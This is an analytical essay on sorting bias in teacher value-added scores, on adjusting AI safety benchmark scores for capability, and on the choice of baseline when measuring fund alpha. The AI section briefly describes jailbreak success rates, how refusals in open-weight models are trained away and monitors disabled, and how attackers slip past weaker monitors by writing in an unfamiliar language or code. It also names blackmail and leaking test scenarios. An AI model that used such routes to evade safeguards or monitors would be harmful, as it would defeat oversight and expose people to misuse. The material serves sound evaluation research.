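Schools rarely assign students to teachers at random. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, says assignment usually depends on the school's opinion of a child's ability and personality, the parents' preferences and their skill at getting them met, the teacher's specialties, and chance factors such as the date the child enrolled. Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, point out that a principal may also reward teachers with easy classes.

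Last year's score captures some of the differences between students, but not all. Suppose two girls got the same score last spring, but the principal knows that one of them had flu on the day of the test. She will probably do better this year than her score predicts, and her teacher will get the credit. This does little harm if such children are spread evenly across classes, but it causes bias if the principal tends to put them with the same teacher.

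Information missing from the data doesn't always cause bias, however. In *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger argue that a trait such as a child's motivation only adds noise if the people who assign students to teachers can't see it either. They also think a district's records may contain much the same information that principals use. If so, the controls could be enough even though a great deal about each child goes unrecorded.

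Rothstein divides a class's average residual into the teacher's effect, a sorting bias that follows the teacher from year to year, a sorting bias that changes each year, and noise. Averaging over many years removes the noise and the changing bias, but not the persistent bias. For example, a teacher known for handling hyperactive children well may be assigned several of them every year. If her students score 0.05 below their predictions for that reason alone, her value-added will be 0.05 too low however many years of data the district collects. That is about half a standard deviation of teacher effects, enough to make a good teacher look average.

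### Rothstein's test

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect her students' third-grade scores. In 2010 Rothstein used this fact to test value-added models. In the version that Goldhaber and Chaplin examine, the researcher predicts students' third-grade scores from their fourth-grade scores and their fifth-grade teacher. If schools randomly assigned students with the same fourth-grade score to fifth-grade classes, knowing the fifth-grade teacher should not improve the prediction.

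It improved the prediction by a statistically significant amount, so schools seemed to be grouping students by something the latest score did not capture. Rothstein concluded that policies based on the models "will reward or punish teachers who do not deserve it". Some researchers used the test to choose which districts to study, and others used it to criticise public value-added scores for Los Angeles teachers.

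Goldhaber and Chaplin replied that the test can fail an unbiased model, even when students with the same prior score are assigned to teachers at random. Value-added is biased if teacher assignment is related to the unexplained part of the *current* score. The test instead looks for a relationship with the unexplained part of an *old* score, which contains different things, including the effect of the teacher in between.

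In a hypothetical school, the principal assigns students to two fifth-grade classes using only their fourth-grade test scores, with everyone above a cutoff in one class and everyone else in the other. Fifth-grade scores rise in a straight line with fourth-grade scores, so controlling for the fourth-grade score removes the difference between the classes, and the teachers' value-added estimates are unbiased. But a year earlier, the school had split the same students by their third-grade scores, and the top class had the better teacher. This put a kink in the relation between third-grade and fourth-grade scores. A straight line doesn't fit the kink, and fifth-grade class assignment is correlated with part of the error. Fifth-grade teacher assignment therefore predicts third-grade scores even after controlling for fourth-grade scores, although the school never sorted students on anything hidden.

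Rothstein's test also requires a separate coefficient for every teacher, each estimated from perhaps a class or two of children. Having so few observations per coefficient can bias the estimates, so Josh Kinsler examined how the test behaves in small samples. Cory Koedel and Julian Betts confirmed Rothstein's basic result for value-added from a single year but, according to Goldhaber and Chaplin, found no evidence of bias on his test when the estimates used several classes per teacher.

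Chetty and colleagues found the same grouping on older scores in their own district, later identified as New York City. When they added scores from two years back to the controls, the predictive power of value-added changed by only 2.2%. One reason is that a two-year-old score adds little to a prediction of this year's score once last year's is known. Rothstein had also found that this extra control made little difference, and he told them in correspondence that bias from such recorded variables was "too small to matter". He was worried about sorting on things that no district records, and a test that uses only recorded scores cannot show whether that sorting causes bias.

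Researchers partly tested for this bias by linking students to their parents' tax returns. Family income, home ownership, retirement saving, marital status and the mother's age at the child's birth all help to predict test scores, and none of them was in the value-added model. Leaving them out produced a bias of about 0.2%, compared with about 15% if schools had matched teachers to students perfectly on these characteristics. But principals don't see tax returns, so this test provides little evidence about bias from sorting based on what they learn by observing students.

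### Drawing lots for classes

An experiment can test directly whether hidden sorting biases value-added. Researchers estimate value-added from ordinary years, when schools assign students as they like, and then assign the next year's classes to teachers by lottery. If Ms Jones's value-added is 0.10 higher than Ms Smith's, her randomly chosen class should score 0.10 higher on average. If it scores only 0.08 higher, a fifth of the predicted difference was not real.

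That fraction is called *forecast bias*:

forecast bias = 1 − λ

λ (lambda) is the slope from regressing students' scores, after random assignment, on their teachers' earlier value-added. In the example, λ is 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8, so forecast bias is 20%.

In a study published in 2008, Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger ran such an experiment with 78 pairs of teachers in Los Angeles. Each pair taught the same grade at the same school. Principals drew up the class lists, which were then randomly assigned within each pair. The Measures of Effective Teaching project did something similar with 1,591 teachers in six districts, including New York, Dallas and Denver. It measured the teachers in 2009–10 and randomly assigned their classes for 2010–11.

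Neither experiment found significant forecast bias, but both were too imprecise to rule out substantial bias. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues put the margin of error at plus or minus 35 percentage points for the first experiment and 20 for the second. Rothstein gives standard errors of about 0.2 or higher for such experiments, which implies a margin of about 40 points or more. The estimates were imprecise partly because some students did not end up with the teacher they were randomly assigned.

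The lotteries also took place within schools, so they could show whether value-added ranks colleagues correctly, but not whether it fairly compares teachers in rich suburbs with those in poor neighbourhoods. In a third experiment, Steven Glazerman and colleagues paid teachers in the top fifth on value-added to transfer to low-income schools, and chose at random which of the willing schools would get them. Scores rose in elementary schools but not in middle schools. The team did not check whether the rise was as large as value-added predicted, so the experiment provides no estimate of forecast bias.

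### When a teacher leaves

Chetty and colleagues wanted a more precise answer than lotteries could give, so they looked at routine staff changes in schools. In their data, 30% of teachers switched grades within the same school from one year to the next, 6% moved to another school in the district, and another 6% left the district.

Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and one of the teachers leaves. Her replacement's value-added is 0.3 higher. The average value-added of the fourth-grade staff has gone up by 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1, so if value-added is right, the average fourth-grade score should go up by 0.1 too. The method generalises this:

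1. Estimate each teacher's value-added without using scores from the two years being compared, so that one lucky class cannot affect both sides of the comparison.
2. Average these estimates over all the teachers in a grade, for each of the two years, and take the change.
3. Take the change in the grade's average test score over the same two years.
4. Regress the changes in scores on the changes in value-added, across all schools, grades, subjects and years. The slope is λ.

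Using the average for the whole grade avoids bias from sorting between classrooms. A parent can get a child moved from one fourth-grade class to another, but the child stays in the fourth grade, so the average does not change. The method does require that the intake of students does not improve or worsen at the same time as the teaching staff. Chetty and colleagues think this is reasonable because few families move house over one teacher.

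The value-added estimates came from records on 1.37 million students, and the regression used about 60,000 year-to-year changes. The slope was 0.974, so forecast bias was 2.6%, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was 9.1%. When a teacher in the top 5% arrived, a grade's average score rose by 0.042, while the same children's scores from the year before rose by only 0.008. Another check used middle schools, where students have different teachers for mathematics and English. As expected, better mathematics teachers did not raise English scores much.

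The method also showed which controls did the work. Chetty and colleagues re-estimated value-added with fewer controls and measured the forecast bias each time:

| Controls in the value-added model | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Year and grade only | 66% |
| All the usual controls except prior scores | 45% |
| The student's prior score in the same subject | 10% |
| The student's prior scores in both subjects | 5% |
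| The full model | 2.6% |

Controlling for ethnicity, special-education status, absences and other student characteristics still left nearly half of the predicted differences between teachers unexplained by teaching. Controlling for a prior score in a single subject removed far more of the bias than all of those controls together, probably because schools assign students to classes largely on past performance and related factors. A baseline factor can therefore remove most sorting bias if it is close to what people use to sort.

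Bacher-Hicks and colleagues repeated the analysis in Los Angeles with seven years of data on about 590,000 students. Teachers' effects on elementary mathematics varied much more there than in New York, with a standard deviation of 0.288 against 0.163. The researchers again found no significant forecast bias, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A teacher's value-added at one school also predicted their results at another, even when the two schools had very different average scores. This is partial evidence that value-added can be compared across schools, which the within-school lotteries could not test.

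### Rothstein's objection

Rothstein ran the same analysis on elementary schools in North Carolina, using Chetty and colleagues' code. His results were almost the same, with a slope of 1.030 when he compared changes within the same school and year. He then replaced students' current scores with their scores from the year before they had those teachers.

When the average value-added of a grade's staff rose by 0.10 from one year to the next, the incoming students' prior achievement was about 0.014 higher than that of the previous year's students. The slope of this relationship was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.021, when it should have been zero. Chetty and colleagues found the same pattern in New York, as did Bacher-Hicks and colleagues in Los Angeles. If better students arrive along with better teachers, the teachers get credit for both, and the method understates forecast bias.

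Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing teachers. A teacher who appears in the data for only one year has no value-added estimate from other years, so Chetty and colleagues had dropped such teachers and their students from the grade average. But the average protects against pushy parents' influence on class assignments only if it covers the whole grade. In the extreme case where only one of five classes remains, the method compares one class with another, and the bias from sorting returns.

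When he controlled for the change in students' prior scores in the same sample, the slope fell from 1.030 to 0.933. When he put the missing classes back and treated their teachers as average, it fell to 0.904 without that control and 0.860 with it. His preferred estimate was about 0.85, which implies a forecast bias of about 15%.

### The reply

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, rejected both the remedy for missing teachers and the test on prior scores.

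Treating an unknown teacher as average creates its own bias, because teachers in the same school tend to be alike. In New York, the value-added of departing teachers and their replacements had a correlation of about 0.2. Suppose a teacher with value-added of −0.10 leaves and an unknown teacher replaces her. The best guess for the replacement is −0.02, so the true improvement is 0.08 on average. Treating the replacement as average makes the predicted improvement 0.10, so the slope of true improvement on predicted improvement is 0.8 even though value-added contains no bias. In a simulation with a fifth of teachers missing and a true slope of 1, treating the missing teachers as average reduced the estimated slope to 0.93.

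Chetty and colleagues preferred to use only grades where no teacher was missing. The table gives the slopes from all three places. The regressions behind them allow for differences between years but not for changes specific to one school.

| Sample | New York | North Carolina | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing teachers and their classes left out | 0.974 | 1.097 | 1.030 |
| Only grades with no missing teachers | 0.990 | 1.081 | 0.973 |
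| All classes, missing teachers treated as average | 0.877 | 0.936 | Little changed |

The middle row is the best evidence on their side because it requires no assumption about missing teachers. Rothstein calls these estimates imprecise, but their standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 are small enough to make a slope of 0.85 unlikely. However, the complete grades make up less than a third of the data in New York and North Carolina, and schools with no missing teachers may be calmer than the rest. The simulation also accounts for a fall of about 0.07, while the slope actually fell by 0.10 in New York and 0.16 in North Carolina between the top and bottom rows. Treating missing teachers as average probably explains much of Rothstein's lower slope, but perhaps not all of it.

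Chetty and colleagues argued that value-added and prior scores can move together without sorting, because both come partly from the same tests. Suppose a school's mathematics lessons suited the 1993 test unusually well. Children who were in fourth grade that year reach fifth grade in 1994 with high prior scores. The fifth-grade teacher also taught in 1993, so that year's high scores raise her value-added too. She leaves after 1994, and her replacement comes from elsewhere. Between 1994 and 1995, the staff's average value-added and the students' prior scores both fall, although the children are no weaker.

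They simulated a district with shocks like this one and randomly assigned students to teachers. The slope on prior scores was 0.138, almost exactly what Rothstein had found in North Carolina, while the slope on current scores was close to 1, as it should be.

In the real New York data, some teachers had moved up a grade with their students, which directly ties value-added to prior scores. Ignoring the changes in staff quality due to these teachers cut the slope on prior scores from 0.171 to 0.052, a value no longer statistically significant. The slope on current scores fell only from 0.957 to 0.923. If the link with prior scores had reflected better students, removing it should have lowered the slope on current scores more. In North Carolina, the same step cut the slope on prior scores only to 0.08, and the slope on current scores was 1.00.

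Rothstein had anticipated the argument about shared tests. He predicted students' scores from ethnicity, free-lunch status, special-education status and similar facts rather than from test scores, because a lucky test year does not change a characteristic like ethnicity. He still found a slope of 0.035 in North Carolina, about four standard errors from zero. Chetty and colleagues answered that the link was small and that they had found nothing like it in New York using parents' income and other tax data.

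Both sides seem partly right. The demographic result shows that changes in staff and students did coincide a little in Rothstein's North Carolina sample. But this pattern disappeared when he restored the missing classes (the slope fell to 0.001), so it came from how the sample was built rather than from good teachers following good students. The simulation shows that most of the 0.144 could arise without sorting bias, so correcting for all of it is risky.

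### Accurate on average, unfair to some

The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. They agree that the original calculations are correct, that very similar patterns appear in three different school systems, and that value-added carries real information about teachers' effects on test scores. Chetty and colleagues say that all the studies find that at least 86% of the difference in value-added between teachers is real. That figure is slightly too high, since one of Rothstein's estimates was 83.2%.

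The remaining dispute matters little to a district that wants to know how much scores would rise if it hired teachers with higher value-added. If the forecast bias were 15%, the district would get 85% of the gain it expected. Multiplying every teacher's value-added by 0.85 would make the forecasts right on average, but it would leave the ranking of teachers unchanged, including any mistakes in it.

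A teacher facing dismissal cares about those mistakes. Her complaint would be about what Chetty and colleagues call *teacher-level bias*, the gap between her own true effect and the score she would get with unlimited data. This bias can be large while forecast bias is zero. Take four invented teachers:

| Teacher | True effect | Error from sorting | Value-added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
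| Bea | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Cal | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Dee | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

Ana and Bea have an average true effect of +0.10, and Cal and Dee average −0.10, both as their value-added scores predict. A lottery or a staff change would therefore show no forecast bias. Yet every score is wrong by 0.05, and a principal who had to dismiss either Cal or Dee could not tell from their scores that Cal is a much better teacher.

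Chetty and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely, because the errors have to offset each other exactly for forecast bias to be zero. In symbols, with μ for a teacher's true effect and b for the lasting error from sorting,

λ = [var(μ) + cov(μ, b)] ÷ [var(μ) + var(b) + 2 cov(μ, b)]

λ equals 1 only if b doesn't vary or if cov(μ, b) is exactly −var(b). But a study can show only that λ is close to 1, not that it is exactly 1. The covariance is also probably negative. Rothstein cites an estimate by Hedvig Horváth that the correlation between true effects and sorting errors in North Carolina is −0.3, as one would expect if principals gave difficult children to their best teachers. With that correlation, λ can be exactly 1 even when the variance of sorting errors is 9% of the variance of true effects.

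Rothstein applied the same formula to his own results. A λ of 0.85 means that the variance of the errors is about 18% of the variance of true effects if the two are uncorrelated, and 32% if their correlation is −0.3. He gives a range of 10% to 35%, which allows for a λ of up to 0.9 and some rounding. Even if the scores had no noise, more than a quarter of the teachers who appeared to be in the bottom tenth would not belong there, and more than a third would not with the negative correlation.

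These figures depend on the correlation, which the teacher-switching method cannot measure. Under looser assumptions, Rothstein's range is 4% to 100%. Chetty and colleagues agree that their method does not estimate teacher-level bias, and they concede that this bias could be larger than Rothstein suggests even if forecast bias is smaller. They want new experiments to measure it directly.

Teachers with unusual classes are most at risk of biased scores, and staff changes can reveal the least about them. If honours mathematics teachers never moved to ordinary classes, staff changes could not show whether their scores were too high. Chetty and colleagues did observe such moves in New York, but λ is an average over all moves, so a few specialists have little influence on it.

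## Would sorting bias recur in capability-adjusted safety scores?

A form of sorting bias would probably recur, because the company that makes a model capable also decides how much safety work to do on it. In a school, the baseline is last year's test, which measures what students could do before they met their teacher. Researchers usually measure a released model's capability only after its safety training, so the model's baseline partly reflects the developer's choices.

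Developers with the most capable models may also spend more on safety, train on different data, serve customers in more languages, or keep their models' weights private. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it.) The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources its developer puts into them. It also found open-weight models especially hard to protect, because users can cheaply train away refusals and switch off any separate monitoring program.

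The gaps between developers can be very large. In *XL-SafetyBench*, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% against Mistral Large 3. Models from the same developer never differed by more than about 12 points. Release policy explains at most part of the gap between developers. Mistral's model has open weights, but so does Qwen3.5, which resisted attacks better than any of the GPT, Gemini or Grok models.

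Sorting had less scope to bias teachers' value-added scores, because families sort mostly by choosing a school, and Chetty and colleagues found that 85% of the variation in value-added was within schools.

### Safety work that rises with capability

Suppose each extra point of capability raises a safety score by b points, and the developer's safety work supplies the rest. With everything measured as a difference from the panel average,

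safety = b × capability + effort

Suppose also that developers of more capable models do more safety work:

effort = d × capability + remainder

Putting the second equation into the first gives

safety = (b + d) × capability + remainder

If the remainder is unrelated to capability, a regression of safety on capability will have a slope of b + d. The adjusted score is then only the remainder, the effort beyond what is usual for that capability level.

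If b = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the slope is 0.5, as in the earlier invented example. A developer whose model is 30 capability points above average gains 9 safety points from capability and 6 from extra safety work. The line predicts all 15, so the adjusted score is zero. A developer with an average model and average safety work also gets zero, so the leading developer gets no credit for its extra work. If d were negative, perhaps because the leaders rushed, the adjustment would favor them instead.

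A weak correlation between safety and capability does not rule out this bias. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variance in their resistance to attacks. But capability can also make a model easier to attack, for example if an attacker writes in a language or code that the model understands and a weaker monitoring program does not. If b were −0.2 and d were +0.2, the fitted slope would be zero and the adjustment would change nothing. The leading developer would then get no credit for the 6 points of extra work it had done to offset its model's greater vulnerability.

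In the New York school data, the relation corresponding to d was tiny. An extra $10,000 of parental income was associated with an increase in teacher value-added of less than 0.0001 standard deviations. For AI developers, d is unknown because outsiders see the results of safety work but not the effort.

### Estimating the slope within one developer

Value-added researchers can reduce this error by giving every teacher her own constant in the regression:

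score = teacher's constant + (coefficient × student characteristics) + error

Chetty and colleagues included a constant for each teacher, which limited the comparison to students of the same teacher. They illustrate why the constants matter with a model that controls for which school a student attends. Without teacher constants, the regression would attribute every difference between schools to the schools, and the average teacher would appear equally good at every school. Including the constants allows the regression to separate school effects from teacher effects, but only if some teachers have worked in more than one school.

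The AI version would give each developer its own constant and estimate the capability slope by comparing models from the same developer. It would need several models per developer that differ widely in capability but had the same safety training.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Chetty and colleagues point out that a teacher's constant captures only her average quality, so some of the error remains if her quality changes from year to year along with the students she gets. They expected this error to be negligible for teachers, but it may not be for AI developers, who can change their safety methods at the same time as they release a more capable model. A slope estimated from successive generations would include the growth in the developer's safety work, which the method was supposed to exclude. It would be better to estimate the slope from large and small models released together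 with the same safety training.

*XL-SafetyBench* includes three pairs of models, each pair from a single developer. Attacks succeeded 12 points less often against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-5-mini, and nearly 7 points less often against Gemini 3.1 Pro than against Gemini 3 Flash. They succeeded 3 points more often against Claude Opus 4.6 than against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each pair spans two versions of the product line, so the differences could come from capability or from changes in safety training.

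Only six developers contributed four or more of Wang and colleagues' 41 models. Within those developers, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks, similar to the −0.16 and +0.34 across all models. This similarity offers little reassurance because the developers differed from one another, with OpenAI's and Mistral's correlations having opposite signs. Also, with only four models, two unrelated scores will rank them in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order one time in twelve.

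### When the capability score is noisy

The adjustment can also err the other way, by removing too little. Random error in the capability score flattens the fitted line, as it did with Jensen's market index, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let r be the score's reliability, the share of its variance that is not noise. Leaving aside safety work that rises with capability,

fitted slope = r × b

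On average, the adjustment then removes only a share r of capability's effect and leaves 1 − r of it in the adjusted score. At a reliability of 0.8, 20% remains. If b is 0.5, a model whose true capability is 30 points above average gets 15 safety points from that capability. The adjustment removes 12 of them, and the developer gets credit for 3 points of safety work it didn't do.

Plotting the adjusted scores against the capability scores would not reveal sorting bias, because the adjusted scores are residuals, which are uncorrelated with measured capability even when it is a poor measure of actual capability.

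Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Correcting for Test Score Measurement Error in ANCOVA Models*, describe the error in students' prior test scores as typically large and regularly overlooked. Its size also varies from student to student. Michael Kane (2017), in *Measurement Error and Bias in Value-Added Models*, notes that random errors in prior scores bias predictions of current scores, which in turn biases value-added estimates.

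Wang and colleagues estimated the reliability of capability scores by splitting test questions in half at random and comparing how models did on the two halves. Reliability was 0.96 for MMLU, the broad academic test, and 0.97 for GPQA, which would leave only 3% or 4% of capability's effect in the adjusted score. But this method measures only the error from which questions happen to be on a test. It doesn't account for the possibility that a model is unusually good at one kind of test.

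Comparing different benchmarks gives a lower estimate of reliability. If two benchmarks measure the same ability equally well and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals the reliability of either one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. If 0.73 is the reliability of a single benchmark, about 27% of capability's effect would survive the adjustment. Averaging two such benchmarks would reduce this to 16%, and averaging twelve to 3%. This is a good reason to use a composite, but averaging more benchmarks won't correct for an ability that none of them test.

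Reliability also depends on the panel. Among Wang and colleagues' models, MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points and a typical sampling error of 1.6 points, which gives

r = 1 − (1.6 ÷ 8.7)² ≈ 0.97

In a panel of leading models whose scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same error would reduce r to about 0.72. A line fitted only to the best models could therefore adjust for capability much less completely than one fitted to a mixed group, even on the same test.

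Statisticians can correct for measurement error. In the simplest case, they divide the fitted slope by the reliability, r, so a slope of 0.4 with a reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.5. Lockwood and McCaffrey (2019), in *Impact Evaluation Using Analysis of Covariance With Error-Prone Covariates That Violate Surrogacy*, warn that such corrections rely on an assumption that may fail in practice. This assumption, surrogacy, is that once true capability is known, the measured score carries no further information about the outcome. AI models could easily violate it. An overcautious model might refuse harmless biology questions on a capability test and also refuse harmful requests on a safety test. The same caution would then make its capability score too low and raise its safety score.

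The two biases partly offset each other when b and d are both positive, giving a fitted slope of r × (b + d). With the earlier values of 0.3 and 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the slope is 0.4, and the leading developer gets an adjusted score of 3 for 6 points of extra work. At that reliability, the errors would cancel exactly if d were a quarter of b. Without estimates of both d and r, nobody can tell whether an adjusted ranking favours the leading developers or penalises them.

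### A slope that vanished

*XL-SafetyBench* provides the clearest evidence that a slope fitted across models can mislead. Across its 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation between accuracy and successful attacks weakened from −0.47 to −0.03 after the averages for each model and each language were removed.

GPT-5.4 in Korean shows how to remove the averages. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 47.1% of the time over all languages. Attacks in Korean succeeded 52.8% of the time over all models, 8 points above the overall average of 44.8%. The expected rate for GPT-5.4 in Korean is therefore about 55%. The actual rate was 45.3%, almost 10 points better than expected. On the whole, such better-than-expected safety results did not tend to coincide with better-than-expected accuracy.

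Adjusting these attack rates with the pooled slope would therefore subtract something other than the effect of accuracy in a given language. If the developers of the accurate models also did more safety work, the adjustment would subtract some of the effect of that work too.

The result does not rule out an effect of general capability on safety. A model's average reflects both its general capability and its developer's safety work, so removing the average removes both. The published attack rates imply that about 90% of the variation was between models' averages and about 4% between languages' averages, so the correlation of −0.03 describes only the remaining 6%.

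Sampling noise may have hidden part of a real relation in that remainder, but probably not all of it. The benchmark also tests whether models notice when an ordinary request involves a local taboo, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. Removing the averages lowered that score's correlation with accuracy from +0.84 to +0.23, so the remaining differences in accuracy still carried some information.

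*XL-SafetyBench* also has a problem closer to ordinary sorting bias, in which some teachers get harder classes. Its designers kept attack prompts that had worked on at least one of three older models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. They acknowledge that this may affect the tested models unequally. If newer OpenAI and Google models share weaknesses with their predecessors, they faced a harder test than Claude did, and adjusting for capability would not correct for that.

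### Copying the schools' experiments

Education researchers used lotteries to check value-added, and AI researchers could do something similar with safety methods. They would first use the adjusted scores of released models to predict how much safer one developer's method should make a model than another's. Then they would randomly assign the methods to copies of a single model that has had no safety training, and measure the difference. If the adjusted scores predicted a gap of 10 points and the experiment found 6, λ would be 0.6 and forecast bias 40%.

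Such an experiment could be cleaner than a school lottery because a developer can train two identical copies of a model in different ways, while a child can't spend the same year with two teachers. Training still involves some chance, so each method would need several runs. Researchers could also give the same safety training to models of different capability to estimate b without the influence of d.

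A developer changing its safety method is the counterpart of a teacher changing schools. The school comparison relied on a stable intake of students, and this one relies on the model staying the same while the method changes. Often the model changes too, because the new method arrives with a new release. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get around the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours to get around the second's. The institute attributes such progress to added layers of protection, but the two systems could have differed in other ways. A cleaner test would attack the same model just before and after its developer added a monitoring program.

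Researchers could strengthen that test with a placebo outcome, one that the change should not affect, as English scores were for mathematics teachers. The institute notes that some monitoring programs cover only one category of harmful request. A program that looks for biological misuse should make those requests harder to get through but have little effect on requests about fraud. If both become harder, something else has probably changed.

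Ordinary capability benchmarks could serve as a placebo test for the adjusted safety scores. A researcher would leave one benchmark out of the capability composite, adjust its scores for capability in the same way as the safety scores, and see how much developers still differed. If they differed a lot on a benchmark unrelated to safety, a gap between developers' adjusted safety scores would be weak evidence of safety work.

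Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives some reason to expect such differences. It removed general capability from benchmark scores and found that the remaining pattern was associated with Anthropic's Claude models. The placebo would have to be chosen carefully, however, because safety training can also affect scores on ordinary tests. For example, a model that has learned to refuse any question about poisons may score lower in chemistry.

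### Who could run them

AI developers are much better placed than school districts to settle these questions. They have access to the model before and after safety training, and they can train several versions and test them all in the same way. They also wouldn't have the problem that school lotteries had with children ending up in the wrong class. In principle, a developer could measure the effect of its own safety methods directly and have little need for an adjusted score.

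Outsiders, who have the most use for such a score, usually see only the finished model. They may not know what safety training it had or what monitoring runs alongside it, and they cannot test an undisclosed method by applying it to a model of their own. A developer could run the experiment for them but might not publish a disappointing result.

Open-weight models partly solve this problem. The UK AI Security Institute put them four to eight months behind closed models at the end of 2025, so experiments need not use badly outdated systems. Outsiders would still need a version of the model from before its safety training and enough computing power to train several versions. They would also learn little about protections that depend on the developer hosting the model, such as monitoring programs that users cannot remove.

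Testers who work with developers can get closer to the comparison they need. The institute already stress-tests safeguards with leading companies, and it judges an attack partly by whether the resulting answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Testing the *same* model with and without a particular safeguard would hold capability and training data fixed, so testers would not need to estimate a slope.

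## How much does an adjusted score depend on the baseline chosen?

Changing the baseline can turn a good adjusted score into a bad one, even when the fund, teacher or AI model stays the same. The effect is often small, and most funds, teachers or models keep roughly their old rank. It is largest when the baseline predicts nearly all the variation in the outcome, or when it suits some of those being scored better than others.

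### One contest, two indexes

Roll (1978), in *Ambiguity when Performance is Measured by the Securities Market Line*, imagined a contest for money managers. Each contestant picks a portfolio from the same list of assets and returns to that mix after every period. Judges declare winners and losers each period, and consistent winners count as superior managers. Alpha is a portfolio's distance above or below the securities market line, which gives the expected return for each level of beta. The judges need a market index to draw that line, and Roll argued that judges with different indexes can pick different winners.

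This example uses two invented funds and two invented indexes. One index covers only large companies and earned 6% above the risk-free rate. The other also includes small companies, which had a good year, and earned 7%.

| | Return above the risk-free rate | Beta on the large-company index | Alpha | Beta on the broad index | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund P | 7% | 1.0 | +1.0% | 1.1 | −0.7% |
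| Fund Q | 6% | 1.1 | −0.6% | 0.8 | +0.4% |

Fund P holds shares in many small companies, which had a good year. A judge who compares P with the large-company index credits its manager for the resulting gains, while a judge who uses the broad index treats most of those gains as ones any investor could have made.

In Roll's contest, the right index would leave nothing to judge. Such an index would be efficient, meaning that no other mix of the same assets has a higher expected return at the same risk. Roll and Ross (1994) note in *On the Cross-sectional Relation between Expected Returns and Betas* that, with an efficient index, expected returns lie exactly on a straight line against beta. If some portfolio had a positive alpha, an investor who held the index could do better by moving a little money into it, so the index would not be efficient. Every contestant therefore has an expected alpha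 of zero, and if some have lasting alphas, the index was inefficient.

Alpha can mislead badly when the index is inefficient. Dybvig and Ross (1985), in *The Analytics of Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line*, showed that efficient and inefficient portfolios can then both fall above or below the security market line, so either can have positive or negative alpha. They also offered a partial defence of alpha when it is measured with a risk-free rate, as Jensen's version is. An efficient portfolio must then fall above the line, but a very inefficient one can too. A companion paper, *Differential Information and Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line* (1985), adds that a manager who knows more than the market can still fall below the line.

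Roll (1977) warned in *Critique of asset pricing theory tests* that reasonable market indexes can lead to quite different conclusions, even though they correlate so highly with one another that the choice seems unimportant.

### Skill or a bad baseline

The difficulty is easiest to see in an equation:

measured alpha = skill + error in the baseline + luck

More years of data reduce the effect of luck but don't separate skill from a persistent error in the baseline, so a test of skill is always also a test of the baseline model. Lehmann and Timmermann (2007), in *Performance Measurement and Evaluation*, point out that a fund's alpha is the same quantity that asset-pricing researchers call mispricing. Those researchers usually blame the model when an ordinary portfolio of shares has a non-zero alpha, but people tend to credit or blame the manager when a managed fund has one.

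In principle, an analyst could calculate the ideal baseline from the expected returns of all the assets and how they move together. Lehmann and Timmermann explain that this fails in practice because share prices vary too much for anyone to estimate average returns precisely, and because the calculation becomes unmanageable beyond ten or twenty assets, far fewer than a typical fund holds. Analysts instead choose a baseline in advance, guided by theory, the available data and whatever has explained returns well so far.

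The meaning of alpha has changed as researchers have added factors to the baseline. A single stock-market index once seemed to price most assets fairly well. Researchers then added the size and value factors. They later added momentum, after finding that stocks with high recent returns kept earning returns the existing factors did not explain.

Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) is the best-known example of a changed baseline weakening claims of skill. Carhart found that momentum and the funds' costs explained most of the apparent tendency of some funds to stay ahead of others from one year to the next. A fund that did well last year probably holds shares that did well last year. Such shares tend to keep rising for a while, so the fund can stay ahead even if its manager never meant to bet on momentum.

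The arithmetic is the same as for the size factor earlier. If a fund has an alpha of 3% and a loading of 0.4 on a momentum factor that returned 8%, adding that factor to the baseline lowers its alpha to −0.2%, provided its beta stays the same. The fund's returns haven't changed, but the part previously attributed to skill is now attributed to momentum exposure.

This seems fair if investors could have bought the momentum strategy cheaply somewhere else. If they couldn't, the manager gave them something they would not otherwise have had. Lehmann and Timmermann treat a fund as a possible addition to the assets available to an investor, which suggests that a factor belongs in the baseline only once investors can buy it elsewhere.

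### An index with alpha

Stock indexes allow a placebo test of the baseline. The S&P 500 holds large American companies in proportion to their market value, so a fund that copies it involves no stock picking and should have an alpha of about zero. But *Should Benchmark Indices Have Alpha?* (Cremers, Petajisto and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that the standard models with size, value and momentum factors gave economically and statistically significant alphas to the S&P 500 and to the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies.

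*Alphas in disguise* summarises results in which the four-factor model gave positive alphas to large-company and growth indexes, and negative alphas to value indexes and general small-company indexes. (Growth companies are expensive relative to their accounting value, and value companies are cheap.) A fund that simply held small companies would therefore have looked badly managed.

Cremers and colleagues trace the alphas mainly to how researchers had built the factors. The size and value factors give disproportionate weight to small value companies, which had done well, so the models set too high a benchmark for funds that hold such companies. The usual market index also includes things other than ordinary American shares, such as closed-end funds, which lowered its return and so raised every fund's alpha.

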